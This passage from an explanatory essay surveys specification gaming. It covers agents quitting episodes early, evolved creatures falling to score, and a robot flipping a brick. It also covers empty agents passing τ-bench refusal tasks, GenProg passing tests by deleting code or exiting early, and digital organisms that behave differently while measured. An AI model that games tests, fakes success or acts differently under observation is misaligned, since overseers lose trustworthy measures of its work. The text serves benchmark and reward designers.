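Simulated walking robots can get stuck in a similar way. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained such robots with policies that were each a grid of numbers converting the state of the body into movements. Their method changes all the numbers slightly at random, runs one episode with that change and another with the opposite change, and moves the policy towards whichever scored higher. When the reward included a survival bonus, the method could produce robots that stood still for a thousand time steps.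 They describe these policies as likely local optima.

An invented example shows why a robot might get stuck there. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step that it stays upright and 1 more for each step that it moves forward, for up to 1,000 steps:

| Behaviour | With survival bonus | Without survival bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 |
| Walks clumsily and falls after 100 steps | 200 | 100 |
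| Walks well for 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |

With the survival bonus, a robot that stands still has to give up 800 points before it can learn to walk well. A method that makes small changes and keeps whatever scores higher will tend to reject the robot's first clumsy steps. Without the bonus, even a clumsy walk scores higher than standing, so Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus from the reward during training.

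This is case (c). A stronger walker would not stand still, because it would collect the same bonus and earn more for moving. The method could also find such walkers. On the benchmark's humanoid robot, it found policies of the same simple kind with average rewards above 11,500, the highest in the literature at the time. But results varied widely with the random numbers used in training, and small changes to a high-scoring policy could make the humanoid fall early.

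## When do agents end an episode early to escape penalties?

An agent that loses points at every step and can't win scores highest by ending the episode early, unlike the Tetris program, which put off losing. Researchers have tested this most directly in adversarial imitation learning, because the reward there comes from a formula whose sign a programmer can flip without changing the task.

### Rewards from a classifier

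In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings, without a hand-written reward. A classifier takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. A formula turns D into the agent's reward. The classifier keeps training to tell the expert's pairs from the agent's, while the agent trains to raise D. Ho and Ermon published the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016.

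Here is what three common formulas give for different values of D, using natural logarithms:

| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Under all three reward formulas, behaviour that resembles the expert's earns more. But D lies between 0 and 1, so log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive. Time after the episode ends counts as zero, so log D rewards ending the episode early and −log(1 − D) rewards surviving, whatever the expert did.

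Suppose the agent copies the expert so well that the classifier does no better than chance, and D is 0.5 at every step. With log D as the reward and no discounting, the agent then loses 6.9 points over a ten-step task. If it can end the episode on the first step, it receives only one reward and loses less than that, unless D for that step is below about 1 in 1,000. In a 50-step task, D would have to be below 1 in a quadrillion. Longer tasks therefore require a lower D to deter a quick exit, and quitting can become the true maximum of the score, which is case (a).

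Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the opposite problem, where an agent delays the end of an episode to collect more reward. In their three-state task, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A slower path goes back once from the second state to the first before finishing. The step back earns about 0 because the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With an ideal classifier for this path, the first step earns 0.69 each time and the last one 1.10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the slower path earns a discounted total of 2.44 and the direct path 1.78. The direct path is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

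Jena and colleagues calculate when an agent earns more by never finishing. They assume an idealised classifier that gives a reward R for every expert action and 0 for anything else. The agent copies the expert until the last step, then alternates between wrong and right actions forever. This earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the agent gives up R for the last step and collects about 50R in discounted reward instead.

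### What the experiments found

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of an imitator's success comes from the sign of its reward alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, and fixed an untrained classifier's output, D, at 0.5. The reward, −log(1 − D), was therefore 0.69 at every step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a method that learns directly from the expert's recorded actions.

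The same formula, −log(1 − D), failed when speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on 600 human demonstrations recorded with a virtual-reality headset. The arm had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. With the unrepaired formula, it completely failed to copy the demonstrators.

Jena and colleagues compared the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first needs a key to open a locked door. Apart from the time limit, both end only when the agent succeeds. The other three also have wrong exits. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent can reach the goal or touch lava. These are the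 shares of runs that succeeded:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −log(1 − D), D fixed at 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Learned reward after the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

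The rows with D fixed at 0.5 are the clearest test, because the reward is then a constant penalty that contains no information about the expert. With this penalty, the agent solved Empty every time, since reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. It never solved RedBlueDoors, where it can end the episode sooner by going straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues say that the agent went to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 25 per cent for this test in their text, but 38 per cent in their table.

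With a trained classifier, log D succeeded in 83 to 93 per cent of runs even where there was a wrong exit. A negative reward therefore encourages agents to leave early but doesn't always cause them to. The expert's runs lasted only about ten steps, so the total penalty for following the expert was small and easier for the classifier to outweigh. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, 20 for each of three training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

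*DERAIL* shows that two implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. It tested three implementations of GAIL on the pair of three-state tasks described earlier, one where every reward is +1 and one where every reward is −1. Two implementations matched the expert when the rewards were +1 but did worse than random behaviour when they were −1. The third succeeded with −1 and failed with +1. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could mistake a bias for skill. The same mistake is possible in published comparisons on tasks like Hopper, where an algorithm that always gives positive rewards can get credit for imitation it hasn't learned.

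### Repairing a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues let the classifier decide what the end of an episode is worth. They add an extra state that each run enters when it ends and never leaves. The classifier sees this state in the expert's recordings as well as in the agent's runs, so it can learn whether the expert ends episodes too. The total reward from the final step onwards becomes

r + γr_end/(1 − γ)

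where r is the reward for the final step and r_end is the learned reward in the extra state. With this repair, the robot arm quickly learned to copy the demonstrators.

The formula gives the value of the ending directly, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value step by step. Part of the reason may be that the formula multiplies any error in r_end by 99 when γ = 0.99.

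Jena and colleagues also object that the repair requires access to the environment's code and that learning was slower in their tests. The repair uses the same extra state after every ending, so the classifier can't distinguish reaching the goal from touching lava. In GoToDoor, the repaired agent succeeded in 26 per cent of runs, about what it would get by opening doors at random. But Jena and colleagues wrote their own version, which learns only from recent runs, while the original also reuses old ones, so their result on speed may not apply to the original.

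They prefer log D − log(1 − D), in the last column of the first table, and call it a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. Suppose each expert action earns R and any other action loses R. A detour then loses slightly more than it regains, and leaving through a wrong exit loses R at the step where the expert would have gained R. Neither is worthwhile for an agent that otherwise follows the expert.

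But a beginner that picks the expert's action 20 per cent of the time averages 0.2R − 0.8R = −0.6R per step, so by the quitting condition, its best choice is to leave as soon as it can. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this problem in an earlier method that uses the same formula. At the start of training, the classifier can easily tell the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents often end the episode early. This is case (b), where quitting is best only at the agent's present skill. Neutral rewards had the best results in the grid worlds, but those tasks were short, and a beginner could reach the goal by chance.

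### Road Runner and the wolf

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes Atari agents that kill themselves in Road Runner to earn more points, although it looks as if they are escaping something. The player is a bird that earns points by eating seed and knocking out a coyote. The agents learn to die at a precise moment on level 1, which makes them repeat part of the level. They earn more there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

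The bird loses a life but the game continues, and the agent dies to return to level 1, where it earns more, rather than to avoid a penalty. In the quitting condition, X includes the points from replaying level 1, so dying can be worthwhile even when level 2 would also earn points. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum in which no human player would get stuck. It is case (b) at the agent's present skill, and it probably becomes case (c), because an agent that keeps returning to level 1 gets little practice on level 2.

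A wolf-and-sheep game is a better example of escape. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for each second it took. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* reports that after 20,000 training iterations, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock and die, which lost it fewer points than a long, failed chase. The story spread widely on Chinese social media, where many people compared the wolf to a burnt-out worker.

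The rewards are the same as for the robot and its charging point, so the same formula applies. If a successful chase takes 10 seconds and a failed one takes 20, the wolf should hunt as long as it succeeds more than 9 per cent of the time. If a failed chase takes 60 seconds, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. In both cases a competent wolf should hunt, so the rock is case (b) or (c). This fits the explanation from one of the designers, who blamed too little training and said that the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

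The evidence for this story is weak. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI, summarises a news article that quotes the designer. The newsletter gives the rewards but not the catch rates, the time limit or how often the wolf hit the rock. The story is plausible because the arithmetic works and the experiments on imitation show the same effect under controlled conditions.

### Setting negative rewards to zero

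Designers of walking robots face this problem when they write rewards by hand. A typical reward adds points for moving at the right speed and subtracts points for using too much power or moving abruptly. An untrained robot moves badly, so its penalties can exceed its rewards. If falling over ends the episode, the robot can avoid further penalties by falling.

One fix is to replace any negative total reward with zero at each step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) does this for Go1, a four-legged robot. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, has a similar option called "only_positive_rewards". The option is on by default in the framework's *legged robot config*, which doesn't give a reason for it.

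If rewards can't go below zero, continuing is never worth less than 0, so the robot can't gain by falling. In the main Go1 experiments, the robot received 0 for the step on which it fell and no separate penalty, so it lost only the reward it would have earned by staying up. That loss gives the robot a reason to stay up when its expected future reward is positive, but not when every remaining step would score zero anyway.

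The floor also removes differences between bad steps. Totals of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, so a robot that improves from −5 to −0.1 gets no credit. The floor can even change which gait scores best. Suppose one gait earns 1 point at every step and another alternates between 3 and −3. The steady gait averages 1 with or without the floor, but the floor raises the uneven gait's average from 0 to 1.5.

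*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) instead makes every part of the reward non-negative. The robot earns a limited number of points for using little power, rather than losing points for using power. This preserves more information than a floor on the total reward, because a small improvement in one part still raises the score.

This choice prevents a gradual version of early termination. In the lunar robot's training, breaking a safety constraint raises a termination probability δ, and the algorithm multiplies the reward by 1 − δ. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for power use, for a reward of −2. If the robot also breaks a constraint and δ rises from 0 to 0.9, the reward becomes −0.2, so the violation has raised it by 1.8 points. When no part of the reward can be negative, multiplying by 1 − δ can only lower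 the reward or leave it at zero.

Some recent designs still allow negative rewards. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) limits the reward at each step to between −50 and 50 and applies a separate penalty for falling, which is 4 points after scaling for the length of a time step. Allowing negative rewards preserves the differences between bad steps, but the penalty deters falling only while the robot expects to lose less than 4 points by continuing. Without discounting, a robot that loses an average of 0.01 points per step, at 50 steps per second, would lose 4 points in 8 seconds. A designer who increases the other penalties may therefore have to increase the penalty for falling too.

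Too high a penalty for falling can stop a robot from trying. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on the hardest ground, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a robot trained from scratch tends to halt in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. A common remedy is an extra reward for getting closer to a goal, but that robot could not track its position. Non-negative rewards can have a similar drawback, as when robots stand still to collect a survival bonus.

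### Time limits that look like endings

A time limit can distort the reward for continuing even if the designer chose the rewards well. Training episodes usually stop after a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm may treat this as a termination. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), the limit is sometimes part of the task, as in a race to cover the most ground in a minute. Often, though, the real task has no limit, and the episode is cut off only so that the agent can start again somewhere else.

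Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step forever in a task with no time limit. At γ = 0.99, its future is worth −100. If training cuts episodes off at a time limit and the algorithm treats the cutoff as a termination, it sets the value of the next state to zero, and the last step looks worth only −1. The agent can pass through the same state in the middle of one run and at the end of another, so the algorithm learns an average of these conflicting values. It therefore underestimates the penalty for wandering until time runs out. With positive rewards, the algorithm instead undervalues states, and can treat a safe state as if the agent had died there.

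The fix for a task with no time limit of its own is to set the next state's value to zero only after a real termination. When time runs out, the algorithm still adds the next state's estimated value, as if the run had continued.

Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, and the agent learned much faster. They also trained Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. But the algorithm relies on its own estimate of a future it never observes. The agent needs to explore widely to make that estimate reliable, and Pardo and colleagues recommend starting runs from varied positions.

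Researchers still distinguish between failing and running out of time. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) ends a four-legged robot's episode as a failure if its body touches the ground, but treats running out of time as an ordinary interruption. *SafeExplorer* likewise assigns a cost to falling but not to reaching the time limit.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can wait for 0 points or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but each later step in the trap loses 1, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time can't follow that plan, and in a long enough game the best it can do is never jump. Adding the remaining time to its input fixes this without changing the reward.

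But an agent that observes the time can also exploit the end of the episode. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". The leap gained extra distance, and the fall that would have followed didn't reduce its reward because the episode was about to end anyway. This is the right behaviour for covering the most ground in 300 steps, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep moving afterwards.

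## What goes wrong when a body or an outcome is scored at one moment?

Hopper's dive at the time limit gained distance because nothing after the last step counted. Many scores ignore far more of a run and use only its highest point, its final state, or an average over a few seconds.

A peak score keeps only the best moment, which can be the very start, before the agent has done anything. A final-state score ignores how the state came about, so it gives full credit for whatever was already true at the beginning. An average covers every moment, but in a short trial a single burst of movement can outweigh steady progress. For a creature moving in a straight line, average velocity is the distance from start to finish divided by the time, so two runs with the same endpoints and duration score the same, however the creature moved in between.

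### Tall creatures that fall over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, built from jointed blocks, and the small networks that drove their joints. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Falling turned the energy stored in their height into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to travel further.

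Some invented numbers show why this worked. A creature that crawls at 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in ten seconds. A rigid tower 10 metres tall has its centre of mass 5 metres up, so when it topples, its centre of mass lands about 5 metres to one side. Over the same ten seconds, the tower's average velocity is about 0.5 metres per second, two and a half times the crawler's.

The tower gains nothing after it lands, so a longer trial lowers its average speed. It ties with the crawler in a 25-second trial, and in a 100-second trial the crawler is four times as fast. But evolution can produce a taller tower, and one 100 metres tall would beat the crawler in any trial shorter than 250 seconds, as long as it had time to fall. With no limit on height, falling is the true maximum of this score, which is case (a), and a longer trial only raises the height needed to win.

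Sims instead removed the stored energy before he started measuring. He first ran each simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum, so a tower collapsed before the test began. Without friction, flat ground can't push a falling body sideways, so the collapse didn't move the tower's centre of mass forward.

Sims handled a similar problem in swimming differently. A swimmer could push off once and drift, so he gave more weight to its speed in the final phase of the test. That rule alone would probably not have stopped the towers, because a tower could balance for a while and fall during the final phase.

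With the settling period in place, evolution produced creatures that shuffled, hopped, pulled themselves along like inchworms or crawled on legs. Many were still very simple, and some wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward, but they had to keep moving to score well.

### Two ways to score a jump

Peter Krcah built on this work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that his first score, the peak height of the centre of gravity, produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally the motionless towers described in the first section.

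To close the loophole, Krcah instead scored the greatest height reached by the block that was closest to the ground at the start. Some creatures' scores then improved almost tenfold, but the experimenters watched them move and saw that none of them was jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

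A comparison of three bodies shows how each score went wrong. The jumper is 15 cm tall, its centre of gravity is halfway up, and its whole body rises by 7 cm. The tower is a uniform column 100 cm tall. The pole is also 100 cm tall, but its heavy head puts its centre of gravity at 80 cm, and its foot swings up to 70 cm as it topples. Apart from the jumper's height and the size of its jump, these numbers are invented. The scores are in centimetres:

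| Score | Jumper | Still tower | Toppling pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height of the centre of gravity | 14.5 | 50 | 80 |
| Peak height of the block that began lowest | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | 7 | 0 | about 0 |

The peak height of the centre of gravity is its starting height plus the height of the jump. The jumper's peak of 14.5 cm is 7.5 cm of starting height and 7 cm of jump. Making the body 14 cm taller, which evolution can do by stretching a block, would raise the centre of gravity by another 7 cm, as much as the whole jump does.

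Krcah's fix used a block that starts near the ground in any body, so the tower's score drops to zero. But the height of a foot indicates a jump only while the body stays upright. Once the body turns over, its foot can rise almost as far as the body is long, so a tall creature could still score well by falling, even if it was too weak to jump. Dividing the score by body height wouldn't have fixed this, because with these numbers the jumper would score 0.47 and the pole 0.70.

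The score in the last row of the table subtracts the starting height, which removes the advantage of both the tower and the pole. This score would also have a loophole, because a long body could start flat on the ground and then rear up, raising its centre of gravity without jumping.

Sims had scored his own jumping creatures by the maximum height of their lowest part. Krcah's repair was similar, but it chose the block once, at the start. If the score instead uses whichever part is lowest at each moment, a toppled pole gets nothing once its head touches the ground. It could still score briefly by snapping its foot up while its head was falling, so this rule doesn't fully rule out tall bodies. Sims also proposed averaging the height of the lowest part over the whole run, which would make one such moment worth less.

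If height has no limit, a tall enough tower beats any jumper on Krcah's original score, so the tower is case (a). Yet he mostly describes jumping in that experiment. In the runs that produced jumpers, evolution apparently reached a local optimum that happened to be the intended behaviour. A few good results therefore don't show that a score is sound, since a longer search or a different starting population may find the tower.

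### The flipped Lego brick

Learning agents exploit the same weakness when a designer rewards a state as a sign that the agent performed an action. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Rewarding the arm only for stacked bricks taught it nothing at first, because random movements almost never stack two bricks.

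They therefore added smaller rewards for parts of the task. One gave 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, because they assumed it could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing these rewards, they calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick instead of grasping it.

DeepMind (2020) made the story well known in a slightly different form, in which the agent earned a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. According to a comment under that essay, *Specification gaming*, the reward was a fixed amount for raising that face above 3 cm. So a flip that just cleared the threshold earned as much from that part of the reward as a secure grasp, and lifting the brick higher added nothing to it.

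Another reader of the essay asked whether flipping was a local extremum, and it probably was. Even if a flipped brick had earned 0.25 at all 150 steps, the total would have been 37.5, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks averaged more than 100. Flipping was therefore case (b) or (c).

Popov and colleagues describe another agent that grasped the brick but wouldn't stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Suppose this agent has 100 steps left and needs 5 of them to let go and complete the stack. Holding on earns 25 points, while a successful stack earns 95. If a failed attempt earns nothing, letting go earns more on average only if the stack succeeds more than 26 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds less often than that does better to keep holding the brick, which is case (b).

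Two changes helped the agent learn the full task. One added rewards that increased smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. The other started episodes partway through a successful run, sometimes with the brick already in the hand. When Popov and colleagues started episodes at points all along such runs, the reward for stacked bricks was enough on its own, and all their agents learned the task within a million steps.

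A designer who uses this method can drop the reward for grasping, which removes the loophole. But the method needs a source of successful runs. In this experiment they came from a controller the team had already trained. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could provide them.

### Grading an agent by the final state

Tests of language-model agents often score the final state. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves airline or shop customers played by another language model. The agent follows a written policy and uses tools to read and change a database. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the database with an annotated goal state, so the agent can reach the right result by any route.

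Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that these requests make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent that only returns empty responses passes all of them, so on the airline tasks it beats an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35 per cent.

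The goal states themselves are right, since the database really should stay unchanged. But the final state can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket, read the rules and refused from one that ignored the customer. The overall airline score is

score = 0.38k + 0.62s

where k is the share of impossible requests for which the agent leaves the database alone, and s is the share of possible requests that it completes. The empty agent has k = 1 and s = 0. A perfect agent has 1 for both and scores 100 per cent, so silence isn't the maximum over the whole benchmark. It is case (b), the better choice only for an agent that makes too many mistakes.

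The formula also shows how one overall score can hide a large difference in skill. Suppose one agent never makes a forbidden change but completes only 19 per cent of the possible requests, while another handles half of each kind of request correctly. Both score 50 per cent, although the difference would matter to an airline using them.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent, but at least seven of the runs scored below 38 per cent, including GPT-5 with 30 per cent and DeepSeek R1 with 10 per cent. If 38 per cent of these tasks were impossible requests, an empty agent would have passed 19 of the 50. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of those 19, most likely by changing something it should have left alone. The low score reflects a real fault, because an agent that makes forbidden changes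 can do more damage than one that does nothing.

The empty agent compares even better with other agents when a benchmark measures consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task on all k attempts. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of only about 17 per cent. The empty agent does the same thing every time, so it passes the same 38 per cent of tasks on every attempt and its pass^k is 38 per cent for any k.

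Passing τ-bench's final-state test does not show that an agent understood an impossible request, because the empty agent passes these requests without understanding anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) nevertheless uses τ-bench to study reliability, and calls the test a rigorous criterion that captures whether the agent understood the task.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses τ²-bench, a successor to the original benchmark, and compares its built-in scoring with language-model judges and with checks made when an agent writes to the database. A check at that point could catch a forbidden change that the agent later reverses, which scoring only the final state would miss. It wouldn't detect an empty agent, which never writes anything. The 38 per cent figure comes from the original airline tasks, so users of τ²-bench need to measure the empty agent's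 score again.

One possible fix is to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. The empty agent would then score zero. Another fix is to require the agent to give the correct reason for refusing, though someone then has to grade the reason.

### Scoring a policy that does nothing

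Zhu and colleagues built the empty agent as a test and did not train it to be silent. Designers can run the same kind of test before they train on a score or publish results. They run a policy that attempts nothing on the full set of tasks and check its score. This could be a simulated creature with its muscles switched off or a language-model agent that sends empty replies. The test would also have caught the evolved sorting programs that always returned an empty list.

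The checklist that Zhu and colleagues propose similarly requires a goal state complex enough that random or trivial changes are unlikely to match it, and suitable baselines in published results. They applied the whole checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven in which a positive result didn't reliably indicate success. In one of these, WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks labelled "N/A".

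A do-nothing run would have exposed some of the loopholes in this section but not others:

| Score | Do-nothing run | Result | Exposes the loophole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's average velocity | Tall body, muscles off | Falls and scores well | Yes |
| Krcah's peak centre of gravity | 15 cm body, muscles off | 7.5 cm, against 14.5 for a jumper | Yes |
| Krcah's block that began lowest | Pole, muscles off | About 0 if it stays upright | No |
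| Height of the Lego brick | Arm stays still | 0 | No |
| Final state in τ-bench | Empty replies | 38% of airline tasks | Yes |

When evolution can change the body, a designer has to test unusual bodies as well as ordinary ones. Testing a low, flat creature with its muscles off would have made Sims's original score look safe, because that creature goes nowhere.

The pole and the brick need a second test because exploiting each loophole takes one small action. A designer can try policies that do almost nothing, such as kicking once, making one random shove or giving every customer the same reply. If one of these policies scores nearly as well as a competent agent, the score probably measures something other than the task.

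CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, shows why the second test matters. One type of attack makes a database pause with a SLEEP command, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful if that command appeared in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 per cent. Running an agent that did nothing would not have revealed the flaw, because it would have left no log entry and scored zero.

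Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench by noticing a test that agents consistently passed in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly. Once the team blocked that route, success rates fell by 10 per cent. They also recommend using an automatic solver designed to complete each task correctly. If the solver fails, the task or its grading is broken, a fault that a do-nothing policy can't reveal.

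A sound measure can give a do-nothing policy a score above zero. If 38 per cent of real customers asked for impossible changes, leaving the database alone would be the right outcome for those customers. But readers need to know the do-nothing score to interpret the other scores. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible requests is more informative than rescaling the results so that doing nothing counts as zero. Rescaling would turn 54 per cent into (54 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about 26 per cent, but it assumes that every agent gets the 38 points, and an agent that acts can lose them.

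The designer also needs to compare the do-nothing score with the agent's current score. The warehouse robot scores only 0 for staying in its dock, but its trips currently lose points, so training is likely to favour the dock.

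## When is an empty output the highest-scoring one?

The empty agent passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks because those tasks required no change to the database. An empty output can also get the top score on a task that does require work. This happens when the score counts only faults, since an empty output has none, or when every addition to the output lowers the score.

### Programs that return nothing

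GenProg, the software-repair system from the first section, starts with a set of tests and a program that fails at least one of them. It deletes, copies and rearranges lines of code at random, and favours the versions that pass the most tests.

Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A correct repair would also have passed, so the empty list only tied for the top score. But GenProg's search succeeds as soon as any version passes every test, and returning an empty list is easier than fixing the sort. This is case (a), where the bad behaviour is a true maximum of the score. The program would have failed a test that the output contains the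 same numbers as the input.

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes similar results from his own work on GenProg. One faulty program was a small web server with a security hole in the part that accepts data from users. The five tests mostly requested pages, and GenProg's repair removed the part that accepts data. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

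The programs that slept forever exploited a similar gap, because processor time had a maximum but no minimum. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues add that the missing file gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population.

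Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program passes "finish within ten seconds" and any test that only checks that the output lacks a forbidden phrase. The empty program is the do-nothing run from the previous section, applied to one test at a time.

### Repairs that only delete code

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, measured how often such repairs occur. They examined patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, for 105 defects in real software. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the tests, and correct if it fixes the defect.

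| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, but only delete functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

A patch counts as a deletion if it has the same effect as removing one statement or block, or inserting one command that returns or exits early. GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two defects between them, although its developers had reported repairs for 55.

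Many of the deleted lines were safety checks. If one test makes a check raise a false alarm, and no test needs that check to catch a real problem, a program without the check passes every test. In libtiff, an image-handling library, such a deletion brought back a security hole that would let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. AE had the same totals, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 defects and correct ones for two. Kali is like the policies in the previous section that do almost nothing. Because it did at least as well as the more complex systems, their results on these defects were not evidence that they could do more than delete code.

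Better tests removed the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

They suggest two reasons. First, GenProg's edits may be unable to produce most of the correct repairs. Another system's search included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have produced only three of those. Second, the score gives the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs fail just one test and a half-finished repair scores no higher than the original program. Fixing the score was necessary here, but the search also needed better edits and credit for partial progress.

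GenProg's creators defend some deletions in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They agree that a program can always pass a partial set of tests without meeting the full requirements. But on a simulated web server, GenProg closed a serious security hole by disabling some text replacements, and when they replayed 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. They argue that such a repair may be acceptable when the hole is severe and no human operator is available. This is a reasonable argument for an emergency measure, but it doesn't justify the patches that opened security holes.

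### Exiting before a test can fail

Most of GenProg's 414 patches weren't plausible. They had passed because some tests checked how a program ended but not what it produced. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means success. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only this code. GenProg accepted 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them produced the wrong output on at least one test.

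The tests for PHP had a different weakness. The developers had written the test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could make the script exit with a success code even though a test had failed. Some crashes also counted as passes because the software that ran the tests read only part of the exit code. Only 29 of the accepted PHP patches passed all the tests.

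An early exit has the same effect here as termination in reinforcement learning, because failures that would have come later are never scored. The tests need to run outside the control of the program they test, and a pass should require evidence that every check ran and gave the right output. These precautions apply to any system that writes code and is scored by tests, including a language model.

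### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to do nothing, but only while he was measuring them. Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations. In Ofria's system, those that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations without this advantage affecting the results.

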